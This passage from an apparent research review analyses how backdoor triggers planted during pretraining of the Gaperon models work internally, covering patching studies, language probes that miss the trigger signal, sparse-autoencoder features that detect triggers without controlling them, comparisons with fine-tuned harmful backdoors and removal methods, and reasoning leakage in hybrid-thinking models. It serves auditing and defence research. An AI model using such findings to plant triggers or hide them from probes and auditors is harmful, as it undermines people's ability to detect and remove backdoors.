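At first, the residual stream at each of the French trigger's nine tokens holds information only about that token. To find where the model combines this information, Lasnier and colleagues patched the entire residual stream at one token and one layer at a time. The combined signal usually appeared at the trigger's last token, between 7.5 and 25% of the way through the network. In the largest model, this still happened within the first 4 to 7 of its 40 layers, so the signal may form after a roughly fixed number of layers rather than at a fixed fraction of the depth. An exception was the German trigger in the smallest model, where the signal first formed at a token inside the phrase and moved to the last token only around layer 12 of 16.

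Kulumba and colleagues studied this step more closely for the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model. They replaced the trigger's vectors with noise, then restored the clean residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time. Recovery rose along an S-shaped curve from layer 3 to layer 7, most steeply at layers 4 and 5. When they restored all nine trigger positions instead, recovery was about 100% from the first layer. So the trigger positions hold the necessary information from the start, and the early attention layers gather it at the last token.

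Lasnier and colleagues placed this step slightly earlier in the same model, within roughly the first four layers. The difference is probably due in part to their comparison run, which replaced the trigger with a look-alike instead of noise. When Kulumba and colleagues used common words, which damage the model less than noise does, they also saw a large recovery as early as layer 3.

The gathering is spread across many heads. Kulumba and colleagues patched each of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 separately, and the best one recovered only 2 to 3% of the effect. The ten best together accounted for about 20 to 25%. When they scrambled the nine tokens, all 128 effects were close to zero. An auditor looking for a single "trigger head" in these layers would therefore not find one, even though the layers' combined effect is highly specific to the phrase.

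The scrambling tests showed that the order of tokens within each word matters much more than the order of the words. The next table gives the success rate for each order of the three words. The last column, which is not in the original paper, counts how many pairs of words are still in their original order.

| Order of the words | Switched to French | Pairs in original order |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 98.9% | 3 |
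| 1, 3, 2 | 96.2% | 2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 96.6% | 2 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 96.4% | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 96.4% | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 69.8% | 0 |

Kulumba and colleagues propose that some heads first assemble each word from its tokens, and that the model then adds the three words together at the last position. Addition gives the same result in any order, which would explain why most of the new orders still work. But the reversed phrase fails almost a third of the time, which a simple sum would not explain. The researchers suggest that reversal puts the words in positions that later heads were not trained to handle. Another possibility is that some heads work only if at least one word comes after a word it followed in training, which is true of every order except the full reversal. Testing six orders of one phrase is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

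### The middle layers

After layer 7, the signal stays at the last position, and patching detects little further processing of it. Replacing the output of any one MLP in layers 5 to 30 with its clean version moved the result away from French, with recoveries between −5 and −20%. Kulumba and colleagues treat these negative values as a side effect of the method, because a clean output doesn't fit the surrounding activations, which the model computed from noise.

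The attention in layer 17 is the one clear exception in the middle of the network. It recovered 22% of the effect on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points across prompts. Its role is uncertain, because turning it off did not reliably stop the switch and patching it did not reliably cause one. In a separate experiment, Kulumba and colleagues blocked attention to the trigger's tokens. Blocking it only in the last few layers had no effect, but the switch gradually weakened as they extended the block back towards layer 17. This suggests that some information still arrives from the trigger's tokens about halfway through the network. Lasnier and colleagues also found a head in layer 17 that responded to both the French and the German trigger, so both studies found evidence that something relevant happens in that layer.

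By layer 28, the information needed for the switch is mostly held at the trigger's ninth and last token. Corrupting any of the first eight tokens from that layer onward had little effect, while corrupting the ninth removed the switch completely.

Language probes also fail to detect the signal in these layers. Kulumba and colleagues trained one probe per layer, using 30 sentences in both French and English. The probes identified ordinary French at every layer, but they missed the trigger's signal most clearly in layers 17 to 26, then detected French at the very end. Simple non-linear probes missed the signal too.

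### Is the signal orthogonal to French?

Kulumba and colleagues describe this as an orthogonal encoding, but their evidence doesn't establish that it is one. They mean that the trigger's signal lies at right angles to the direction that separates French from English, so a language probe can't detect it.

A linear probe computes a score from an activation x and reports French if the score is positive:

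score = w · x + b

If the trigger adds a vector t to the activation, the probe's score changes by w · t. Orthogonality requires this change to be zero, but the probe still classifies the prompt as English as long as the new score is below zero. Suppose an English prompt scores −6 and the trigger adds 3 to the score. The activation has moved halfway to the boundary, but the probability that the probe assigns to French has risen only from 0.2% to 4.7%.

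The direction w is also not unique. The probes learned from 60 sentences, and many different boundaries can separate 60 points in 4,096 dimensions. A signal could be orthogonal to the direction of one boundary but not to that of another.

Kulumba and colleagues also tried a more direct test. For each of the 30 pairs of sentences, they subtracted the English activation from the French one, then averaged the 30 differences to get a "natural French" direction for each layer. The differences pointed in similar directions only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the probes miss the trigger, the natural French direction was poorly defined. Averaging 30 vectors that point in different directions still gives a direction, but another 30 pairs could easily give a different one. The researchers acknowledge that this leaves no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to, and say that their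 main evidence comes from the interventions. The interventions can show that the signal is present and that the switch depends on it, but they don't measure its angle to any other direction. The paper's abstract and conclusion still present the orthogonal encoding as a finding.

Even a measured right angle with the French direction would not be very surprising, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. Almost any signal unrelated to language would therefore be nearly orthogonal to French.

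The experiment shows only that language probes can miss a signal that will soon make the model write French. To test whether that signal is separate from the model's own representation of language, one could look for directions in the middle layers that change the model's output language on ordinary prompts, remove them from a run with the trigger, and check whether the model still switches to French.

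### The last layer and the bottleneck

The signal becomes visible as French in the last layer. Restoring the output of that layer's MLP recovered 62% of the effect (standard deviation 8 points), almost three times as much as restoring layer 17's attention, which had the next largest effect. Using common words instead of noise changed the 62% figure by no more than about 3 points. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the last MLP turns the signal into higher scores for French tokens, and that it processes a triggered prompt much as it processes ordinary French.

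They also tested whether the signal could reach the output by another route. In a run with the trigger intact, they overwrote the last position at a single layer with its corrupted version. When the trigger was corrupted with noise, this removed more than 100% of the effect at every layer, leaving the model further from French than corrupting the trigger itself did. When it was corrupted with common words, the overwrite removed around 95% of the effect at the layers they tried (5, 15 and 31).

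The result at layer 31 was guaranteed, as it is for any overwrite of the whole stream after the last layer. The result at layer 5 is more informative. The trigger's other eight tokens were still intact there, and the attention heads in the remaining 26 layers could in principle have gathered the information again, but they didn't restore the switch. This supports the claim that the French trigger depends on one position, with no working backup elsewhere.

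Corrupting the bottleneck can also turn the output into nonsense, so it is not a practical way to disarm the trigger. Kulumba and colleagues did not measure how much the corruption damages the model's ordinary French. Antoun and colleagues have since used sparse autoencoders to look for smaller parts of the bottleneck that control the switch.

The experimental set-up may also make the mechanism look simpler than it is. Both patching studies put the trigger directly before the predicted token and analysed what makes that token French. If the trigger came in the middle of a long question, the signal would have to travel from the trigger's last token to wherever the answer begins, which might involve other heads. After the first word, the French already written probably helps the model continue in French, as earlier output does with any condition, but the patching experiments don't test this.

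### Hidden in the middle, familiar at the end

Lasnier and colleagues report that the trigger uses the model's ordinary language heads, while Kulumba and colleagues report that ordinary language probes can't detect it. These findings can both be true if they apply to different depths. The three shared heads that stand out for French are in layers 27 and 30, whereas the probes miss the signal most clearly in layers 17 to 26. Antoun and colleagues, who come from the same team, interpret the two results together to mean that the trigger forms early, passes through the middle layers in a form that language probes miss, and takes over existing language components near the output.

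The evidence for the late heads is the weakest part of this account. Kulumba and colleagues patched whole attention layers and did not report a consistent positive effect in layers 27 or 30. But they restored a single prompt's activations in a run damaged by noise and measured how much of the gap between French and English scores this recovered, whereas Lasnier and colleagues inserted one head's average output into a run with a look-alike trigger and measured the probability of one particular word. Other heads in a layer can mask a useful head's effect, and noise can disrupt the activations it depends on, so a head can stand out in one experiment and not in the other. Patching the heads in layers 27 and 30 individually under both comparisons would show how much of the disagreement is due to the method.

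If ablating the shared heads hardly affects French, the signal must be able to reach the last MLP without them, and they may be only one of several routes. The two studies' findings agree more firmly on how the process begins and ends. Within a few layers, the model combines the trigger's tokens at the position of the last one, and the signal is close to ordinary French by the time the model chooses a word.

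It is also uncertain whether the three-stage account applies to the German trigger. Kulumba and colleagues excluded that trigger because its patching curves were too noisy to interpret. They attribute the noise to the model's weak German, but that explanation seems incomplete, because the trigger switches the same model to German 98.3% of the time and Lasnier and colleagues got clearer ablation results for German than for French. The noise may come partly from the measurements, which depend on probes and lists of typical words that may work less well for German.

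### Harmful behaviour and triggers added by fine-tuning

A trigger that switches the model's output language only has to select something the model already does routinely. A harmful trigger in a chatbot usually has to overcome the model's refusal training, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether such a trigger would reuse existing components in the same way.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that in a backdoored version of Llama-2-7B-Chat, adding the trigger to a harmful request makes the model's activations resemble those for harmless requests. The trigger may therefore work by interfering with the distinction the model already makes between harmful and harmless requests, much as Gaperon's triggers seem to use its existing language components. However, similar activations alone don't show which components make the model comply.

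The same study found that these triggers were far less specific than Gaperon's. Their position in the prompt hardly mattered, and different trigger words also produced the harmful behaviour. In Gaperon, other Latin phrases of the same length were different enough from the real trigger to serve as no-trigger controls. The accuracy of describing a trigger by its exact wording could therefore vary greatly between models.

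Fine-tuned triggers may also depend on fewer components. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) studied a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that responds to the phrase "Current year 2024". Forcing a single head in the most important layers to spread its attention evenly reduced the attack's success rate by 38 to 60%. In Gaperon, restoring any single head in the early layers recovered no more than about 3% of the trigger's effect. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first comes from disabling a head and the second from restoring one. A success rate can also fall sharply after a small change in scores if the model was close to choosing a different answer.

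In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) removed a backdoor much more cleanly than corrupting Gaperon's bottleneck does. They took 8-billion-parameter models with backdoors planted by fine-tuning and trained an on-off switch for each of many small components. The training rewarded switch settings that removed the backdoor without changing the model's other behaviour. Disabling 0.42% of the components reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 0.4%, while the model kept more than 99% of its general performance.

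Fine-tuned backdoors may be separate add-ons, while triggers learned in pretraining may be part of the model's normal machinery. This is plausible because fine-tuning makes limited changes to a finished model, whereas Gaperon was trained on its triggers while it was still learning both languages. But the difference could also come from the methods, because SafeSeek searched specifically for parts that could be removed without harm and the two patching studies of Gaperon did not. A similar search might find removable parts in Gaperon too.

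The type of component that matters most may also vary. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) identified MLPs as the most important part of the mechanism in fine-tuned backdoors. In Gaperon, an MLP has the largest effect at the output, but only attention can combine information from the trigger's tokens. These studies differ in their models, triggers, behaviours, methods and when the trigger was planted. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would have to plant the same trigger in two copies of a model, one during pretraining and the other by fine-tuning, then apply the same tests to both.

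## Do the signals that reveal a condition also control it?

Signals that reveal a condition often don't control it. Corrupting everything at the trigger's last token can ruin the output, so Antoun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for smaller targets in Gaperon-8B. They then tested which ones reveal the trigger and which control the language switch. Some signals appear on nearly every prompt with a trigger and on almost no other text, yet removing them doesn't stop the switch, and adding them to a clean prompt doesn't cause one.

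### From an activation to features

Written out, an SAE's version of an activation x is:

x̂ = b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, b is a constant vector, and each h is the activation of the feature with direction d. Suppose only features 7 and 12 are active at some token, with values 5 and 2. The reconstruction is b + 5d₇ + 2d₁₂, and removing feature 7 leaves b + 2d₁₂. No reconstruction is exact, so replacing x with x̂ also removes the part of x that the SAE does not reconstruct.

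Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, using 4 billion tokens from Gaperon's pretraining mixture. Triggered texts made up about 0.02% of that mixture, about 1% of an enriched version and none of a third version. Most of the SAEs were JumpReLU SAEs, which set a feature to zero unless its value exceeds a threshold. The others were Matryoshka SAEs, which must reconstruct the activation three times, using a quarter, half and all of the dictionary.

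### What counts as a detector

To find features that respond to a trigger, the researchers compared 5,000 triggered prompts with 10,000 ordinary translation requests and 100,000 samples of pretraining text. The translation requests show which features are active whenever the model is about to write French, even without a trigger, and the pretraining samples show which respond to something common in ordinary text, such as French words or code.

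They scored each feature by F1, which combines precision P (the share of the feature's activations that fall on triggered prompts) with recall R (the share of triggered prompts on which it is active):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect detector scores 1, but the comparison included no phrases that resemble the trigger, such as the fake Latin triggers that Lasnier and colleagues used. So a score of 1 doesn't show that a feature distinguishes the trigger from another odd Latin phrase.

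### Removing features and adding them

The researchers tested up to ten features per SAE, choosing those with the highest F1 and excluding any at 0.05 or below. This selection can find features that detect the trigger without controlling the switch, but it would miss a feature that controls the switch and barely detects the trigger.

For ablation, they ran 100 triggered prompts with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activation, then again with the candidate features set to zero. The drop is how much less often the model switched language in the second run. They counted it only if the model still switched at least half the time with the reconstruction alone, because below that the SAE itself would already have stopped most of the switching.

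For steering, they added one feature's direction to 100 prompts without a trigger:

new activation = old activation + α × m × d

The tested strengths α ranged from 0.5 to 4, and m is an estimate of the feature's highest activation on clean prompts. A language classifier labelled the model's continuations in both tests.

### Near-perfect detectors in every component

Each row of the table is one JumpReLU SAE trained on the enriched mixture at layer 15 of Gaperon-8B. The last two columns show how often the model switched language on triggered prompts.

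| Trigger | Component | Best F1 | Clean prompts switched by steering | With reconstruction only | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.000 | 1% | 97% | 100% |
| French | MLP | 1.000 | 2% | 98% | 98% |
| French | Residual stream | 0.999 | 89% | 82% | 3% |
| French | Residual stream, more active features | 1.000 | 1% | 0% | Not valid |
| German | Attention | 1.000 | 0% | 93% | 96% |
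| German | MLP | 1.000 | 0% | 94% | 90% |
| German | Residual stream | 0.999 | 0% | 92% | 0% |

All three components had near-perfect detectors, but only features in the residual stream gave useful control. The paper's summary for French lists an F1 of 1.000, steering of 0.890 and a drop of 0.790, but these are the best values from different SAEs. Reconstructing the activation with the residual SAEs that reached 1.000 was enough to remove the switch, so ablation could not test their features. This is surprising because their target of five active features per token, instead of one, should normally allow a closer reconstruction.

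In the best French run, 89% of the outputs after ablation were in English, so the model mostly returned to its default. With a larger SAE, ablation cut French from 89% to 28%, but only 47% of the outputs were in English, and the classifier labelled the remaining quarter as neither language. Neither run shows whether the model could still write French when a user asked for it.

The failures in attention and MLPs have a fairly simple explanation. By layer 7, the residual stream already carries the trigger's signal at the last position. An MLP at layer 15 can therefore contain a perfect detector for the trigger even if later layers don't depend on that MLP's output. This fits the patching results of Kulumba and colleagues, in which no MLP in the middle layers promoted French.

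The tests on the 8-billion-parameter model covered attention and MLP features only at layers 15 and 26. They left out the early heads that combine the trigger's tokens, the attention in layer 17 and the final MLP, where patching had found the largest effects. Attention and MLP features in those places might control the switch.

### Layers, languages and types of SAE

The next table gives the best result in each group, so the F1, steering and drop in a row may come from different SAEs. Drops are in percentage points.

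| Trigger and layer | SAE training text | JumpReLU F1 | Steering | Drop | Matryoshka F1 | Steering | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, 15 | Ordinary | 0.946 | 95% | 38 | 0.810 | 2% | 4 |
| French, 15 | Enriched | 1.000 | 89% | 79 | 1.000 | 2% | 6 |
| French, 26 | Ordinary | 0.296 | 5% | 6 | 0.131 | 2% | 1 |
| French, 26 | Enriched | 0.868 | 28% | 6 | 0.959 | 2% | 2 |
| German, 15 | Ordinary | 0.946 | 7% | 2 | 0.957 | 0% | 5 |
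| German, 15 | Enriched | 1.000 | 0% | 92 | 1.000 | 5% | 90 |
| German, 26 | Ordinary | 0.266 | 0% | 62 | 0.137 | 0% | 2 |
| German, 26 | Enriched | 0.743 | 1% | 73 | 0.957 | 0% | 2 |

A poor detector can also be a good place to intervene. With ordinary training at layer 26, no JumpReLU feature had an F1 above 0.266 for German, yet ablating the candidate features cut German output by 62 points, and ablating just one of them cut it by 57. These features may help with German in general. If so, they would also be active on translation requests, which would lower their F1.

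Features from the Matryoshka SAEs detected the French trigger perfectly, but removing them barely changed the trigger's effect. The architecture may still be suitable for control. These SAEs had a target of 10 or 100 active features per token, compared with 1 or 5 for JumpReLU, so the signal could have been spread over more features than the researchers removed. Removing Matryoshka features at layer 15 also suppressed the German trigger almost completely.

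In the 1-billion-parameter model too, intervening at a given layer could induce a language effectively but barely suppress one, or the reverse. At layer 8, steering made 98% of clean prompts continue in French, but the largest drop from ablation was 5 points. At layer 12, ablation cut German by 86 points, but steering produced German only 4% of the time.

### Why was German so hard to induce?

Antoun and colleagues suggest that Gaperon saw too little German for one direction to start it, although removing features could still disrupt it. Their own SAEs trained without triggers cast doubt on this. At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, one residual feature from such an SAE made 93% of clean prompts continue in German, and another made 91% continue in French. (The reconstruction had almost stopped the triggers from working, so there was no valid ablation test there.)

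Another possible cause is that the SAE's training text contained too little German. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that SAEs trained only on English represent other languages poorly and steer towards them unreliably. But the trigger-free SAEs were also trained on very little German, and they still yielded a direction that worked.

The choice of features is a more likely explanation. In the enriched layer-15 SAE with the strongest French results, the same feature was the best detector of both triggers. Because it is active for both, it can't determine which language to write. Removing it could stop either switch, but adding it would not steer the model toward German in particular. Such sharing was common in the 8-billion-parameter model, where 13 of 27 eligible layers had at least one feature with an F1 of 0.8 or more for both triggers. The smaller model had no shared features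 at that threshold.

The steering formula may also be partly responsible. It scales each direction by the feature's highest activation on clean prompts, which should be close to zero for a feature that responds only to the trigger. A feature that never activates on clean prompts would receive no steering. Suppose instead that a feature reaches 50 on triggered prompts and at most 0.5 on clean ones. Even at the highest strength, steering would add only 4 × 0.5 = 2, or 4% of its level on triggered prompts.

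This would explain why the perfect detectors rarely steered. The SAE behind the 89% French result also had a broader candidate with a precision of 0.487, and the paper doesn't say which candidate did the steering. Repeating the test with m taken from triggered prompts would show how many failures the formula caused.

### Why can a perfect detector fail to control?

A detector may have no causal effect on the output. It may be one of several redundant copies. Or it may become active because the model has already selected French. The experiments only partly distinguish between these explanations.

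Ablating ten features at once tests whether the signal is copied among those ten. In attention and MLPs at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, this reduced switching by at most 4 points, so copies within the tested sets can't explain why ablation failed there. The signal could still survive in untested features or in the residual stream itself. Copies seem to matter less in the residual stream, where a single feature accounted for 67 of the 79 points in the best French run and 90 of the 92 in the best German run.

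Backup components can be very hard to find. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes three attention heads in the small model GPT-2 that help it complete a sentence with the right name. The model prefers that name over the competing one by 2.57 logits, and removing all three heads changes this by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component while the main heads are present. They therefore measure the effect of ablating each component before and after removing the main heads, and look for components whose effect grows. In Gaperon, this method would be worth trying on the larger French SAE, where 28% of prompts still switched after ablation.

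A component may also oppose the behaviour it accompanies. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied how four models judge statements true or false, looking at 81 internal directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. As the main signal for the verdict grew stronger, 52 of these directions supported that verdict less or opposed it more. So we can't tell from the words a direction promotes whether it helps cause the output.

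Antoun and colleagues' best evidence for a signal that follows the decision comes from the last layer. The top French feature there was active on 95% of triggered prompts but had a precision of only 19%, and it mostly promoted common French words. Steering with the candidates produced French at most 3% of the time. Ablating all three left the rate of French output about the same, at 71% before and 77% after.

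These features may well reflect a choice made earlier, but that can't fully explain why steering failed. After the last layer, the model only normalises the residual stream and converts it to logits, so adding enough of a direction that promotes French words should make those words more likely. The steering may have been too weak, or the features may have captured only a small part of the French signal.

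Removing a direction and adding it can have different effects because the two interventions differ in strength. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, calculated a direction separating English from Chinese in Qwen 3.5-2B. Steering Chinese prompts towards English at layer 18 of 24 reduced the share of Chinese characters in the output from 89% to 0.3%. Removing the direction at early and middle layers left the share at 89%, while removing it at the last layer reduced the share to 17.6%.

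Steering and removal differed in strength, so comparing them can't establish that the direction is sufficient but not necessary in the middle of the network. Removal set the activation to the average of the two languages, which moves a typical Chinese prompt only halfway to English. Steering used twice the full distance, four times as far. An equally large push in a random direction had little effect in Srivastav's tests, which shows that the direction itself matters.

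### Selecting features for what they do

The gap between detection and control also appears outside backdoors. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scored features in Gemma-2 models in two ways. The input score measures how well the words that activate a feature match the words it promotes. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of the words it promotes. Few features scored high on both. A layer-8 feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero, and strong steering with it made the model repeat "school". A layer-22 feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced fluent sentences about hair.

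Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised steering performance on AxBench from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Prompting still scored about twice as high.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar but smaller gap for a probe that reads truthfulness. They listed the SAE features most aligned with the probe and the features to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Ablating 23 features on both lists flipped 10.5% of answers on average, compared with 5.9% for the same number of features only on the probe's list and 1% for random features. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the figures were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1%. The features only on the probe's list therefore had some effect on the model's answers, but less than the shared ones.

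*WASD* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) selects neurons directly for their ability to produce an output. It starts with an attribution map, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to the next token. Beginning with the neurons that have the highest estimates, the search fixes each one at a high value and changes the prompt slightly. It keeps the neuron only if fixing it makes the original output more likely to survive those changes. Once the output survives at least 90% of the time, the search stops adding neurons and drops any that aren't needed. In Gemma-2-2B, an average of only 1.5 neurons was enough on one dataset and 2.8 on another.

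They also used this method on four Chinese prompts, then held the selected neurons fixed while the model completed English ones. The model wrote Chinese 89.4% of the time, compared with 14.8% when they fixed the five neurons with the highest attribution scores and 60.4% with prompting. So a neuron's large estimated contribution to one output was a poor guide to whether it could control others. Gradient attribution was also misleading in Gaperon, where it ranked all three ineffective last-layer features as important.

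The WASD result is about inducing an output with unusually high activations. Yu and colleagues fixed each neuron at 6.5 times the highest value they had recorded for it, and they didn't test whether Chinese prompts still produce Chinese without those neurons. Their search also selects for neurons that force an output, so it is not surprising that it found better ones for that purpose than a ranking by contribution did.

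### Three results to report separately

An auditor should test detection, suppression and induction on the same feature or set of features, and report each result separately. In the layer-15 SAE with the strongest French results, detection was almost perfect for both triggers. Suppression reduced French from 82% to 3% and German from 92% to 0%. Induction raised French to 89% but left German at 0%. Calling these features "causal handles" would be correct for both languages but would hide the failure to induce German.

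Each result also needs its own checks. For detection, the auditor should test prompts that resemble the trigger, such as other Latin phrases. For suppression, the auditor should check what the model writes instead and whether it can still produce the suppressed behavior on request. For induction, the auditor should compare the strength of the intervention with the feature's normal level on triggered prompts, and confirm that a random direction of the same size has little effect.

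Someone who doesn't know the trigger can run only the induction test, because the other two require triggered prompts. (Antoun and colleagues left the triggers out of the training text for their trigger-free SAEs, but still used triggers to choose the features.) An auditor without the trigger could add features one at a time on clean prompts and watch for unexpected behaviour. In the layer-15 SAE, adding any of the tested features this way would have produced no German, although removing those same features completely stopped the German trigger from working.

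## How completely does a condition separate two behaviours?

In Gaperon-8B, removing one set of features stopped both the French and the German trigger from working, so two conditions can depend on the same parts of a model. The two behaviours that a single condition switches between may also share parts. The possibilities range from a condition that selects between two computations with separate components to one that only shifts the activations of components that run either way.

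An auditor would like to know whether the model's computations under two conditions are mostly separate or mostly shared. If they are separate, testing the model under one condition reveals little about the other, but if they are shared, a flaw found under one probably exists under both. Shared computation may also cause leakage, where behaviour meant for one condition appears under another or with no condition at all. Leakage doesn't prove that the computation is shared, though, because a switch between separate computations could also sometimes fail.

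### Reasoning that continues when it is switched off

A hybrid-thinking model has a reasoning-mode switch. In think mode, it writes its reasoning in a marked block before it answers. In no-think mode, the block stays empty and the model should answer directly. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the switch works in Qwen3-8B. The table gives the results on AIME24, a set of competition maths problems. It counts reflection words, such as "wait" and "hmm", over all answers.

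| Model and mode | Accuracy | Average tokens | Reflection words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, think | 63% | 11,394 | 12,184 |
| Qwen3-8B, no-think | 24% | 4,062 | 184 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, no switch | 7% | 1,729 | 0 |

(The paper's text gives 646 reflection words for no-think mode on AIME24, but in its table that figure belongs to MATH500, an easier set of maths problems.)

The switch clearly has an effect, but the no-think answers are still more than twice as long as those of Qwen2.5, used as an example of a model that only answers directly. In one no-think answer, Qwen3-8B left the reasoning block empty, then wrote "Wait" and corrected itself in the visible text.

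These averages are more likely to come from many no-think answers working through the problem at some length, without the usual signs of reflection, than from a switch that sometimes fails completely. If 24% of the no-think answers were ordinary think-mode answers and the rest resembled Qwen2.5's, the average length would be 0.24 × 11,394 + 0.76 × 1,729, or about 4,050 tokens, which is almost exactly the measured length. Accuracy would also be close, at about 20%, but there would be about 2,900 reflection words instead of 184. This is only a rough check, since Qwen2.5 is a different model.

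Wang and colleagues also used another language model to classify the answers of three Qwen3 models, and it labelled 92 to 100% of the no-think answers as containing reasoning in their visible text. This is weak evidence of leakage, because the only prompt printed in full in the paper includes the instruction to "reason step by step", and a model that does so in its visible answer is following that instruction. In the judged run on AIME24, Qwen3-8B produced only 24 reflection words in total, yet the judge labelled 98% of its answers as containing reasoning, probably because it counted ordinary mathematical working.

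### A fairer comparison

Qwen3 is newer than Qwen2.5 and had different training, so it might write longer and better answers even without being trained to think. To remove this confound, Wang and colleagues trained three models from the same 7-billion-parameter base: one on 80,000 examples with reasoning, one on 80,000 direct answers, and a hybrid on 80,000 examples of both kinds in a ratio of 5 to 4.

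In think mode, the hybrid performed about as well as the model trained only on reasoning. In no-think mode on MATH500, its responses averaged 2,971 tokens, compared with 430 for the model trained only on direct answers. They also contained 64,622 reflection words in total, while the direct-answer model's contained none. The hybrid was much more accurate (77% against 53%), so the leaked reasoning seems to have helped.

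This is much better evidence of leakage. The hybrid was trained on fewer than half as many direct answers as the model trained only on those, but that alone wouldn't teach a model to write "wait". The amount of leakage is hard to predict, though. On AIME24, the same hybrid wrote 854 tokens on average and a single reflection word. Another model in the paper, also trained on a mixture of 80,000 examples, produced 5,917 reflection words on MATH500 instead of 64,622.

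Four changes to training made no-think answers shorter:

- using more data, up to 140,000 examples
- taking the reasoning examples and the direct answers from different questions
- raising the share of direct answers moderately
- training on reasoning first, and on the mixture afterwards

With 20,000 examples, the last change cut the average no-think answer on MATH500 from 2,214 tokens to 870. The researchers suggest that reasoning examples dominate training when the two kinds are mixed from the start, but they haven't tested this.

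Their final recipe combined the larger dataset with two-phase training. On MATH500, it reduced reflection words in no-think mode from 5,917 to 522, while accuracy stayed at about 63%. On MMLU-STEM, a set of science and maths questions, no-think accuracy fell from 81% to 61%, although they say that the recipe maintains accuracy. The recipe evidently removed some useful reasoning.

Newer models show a similar trade-off. In *HRBench*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six hybrid models on maths, science and code. The table gives averages over five benchmarks for five of the models.

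| Model | Accuracy, think | Tokens | Accuracy, no-think | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.9% | 16,400 | 42.4% | 5,500 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 36.4% | 19,700 | 24.5% | 800 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 51.5% | 13,500 | 27.0% | 915 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | 67.4% | 3,200 | 63.7% | 1,700 |
| Kimi-K2.5 (1.1T) | 73.9% | 8,900 | 72.3% | 2,400 |

The two models that wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens in no-think mode lost 12 and 25 points of accuracy, while the other three either lost less than 4 points or gained. The models' design may partly explain this difference, because those two use effort levels and a token budget instead of an on-off switch. Ning and colleagues didn't count reflection words, so the longer answers aren't necessarily leakage.

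### Do the two modes use different components?

Giving each mode its own components can show whether sharing them causes leakage. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team as the 2025 study, gives every layer two MLPs, one for each mode, and leaves the attention shared. The last mode command in the prompt determines which MLPs run for the whole answer.

They trained this model and an ordinary one from the same version of Qwen3-4B. On AIME24 in no-think mode, separate MLPs reduced reflection words from 6.01 to 0.35 per answer and length from 8,665 to 4,101 tokens, while accuracy rose from 35% to 45%. Think-mode accuracy hardly changed. So some of the ordinary model's leakage probably came from training one set of MLPs for both modes. With Qwen2.5-7B on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, reflection words also fell, from 3.22 to zero, but answers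 grew from 2,910 to 3,857 tokens.

A model built with separate parts also doesn't show how an ordinary hybrid works. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to examine layer 13 of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. They forced the no-think mode by keeping the reasoning block empty. Among the 20 most active features in each mode, peak activations were higher in think mode (about 75, against 60), but the average was lower (9.0, against 11.7). They conclude that the two modes work in fundamentally different ways.

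The experiment can't establish whether the two modes use different components, because it used a separate SAE for each mode. Two SAEs often learn different features even from the same activations, and these two also differed in their training text, batch size and number of passes through the data. Text that reasons in words should also activate different features from text that consists mostly of equations, even if the same components produce both.

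Cheng and colleagues then suppressed the three most active think-mode features. Each suppression damaged the formatting of the mathematics, and one also made the model ramble. But they suppressed these features only inside the reasoning block, so the experiment doesn't show whether no-think mode needs them too. Training one SAE on both modes and suppressing the same features in each would be a better test.

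Two other results suggest how the modes might be related. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) reports that on GPQA, Qwen3-4B's activations change more from token to token in no-think mode, possibly because the model packs its reasoning into fewer tokens. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that, in both modes, three Claude models and Qwen3-32B were about as easily impressed by specious numbers as by plausible methodology. Shared computation would explain a shared weakness, but separate computations could also have learned it from the same data. The evidence on this switch is mostly behavioural. A more direct test would be to copy activations at the last prompt token from a think run into a no-think run and see whether long reasoning follows.

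### Asking for a trait to prevent it

Developers sometimes use a condition only during training. In inoculation prompting, they begin the training examples with an instruction to show an unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when the model is in use. The "bad" token of Korbak and colleagues had a similar purpose, but the inoculation instruction is an ordinary sentence that the model already understands.

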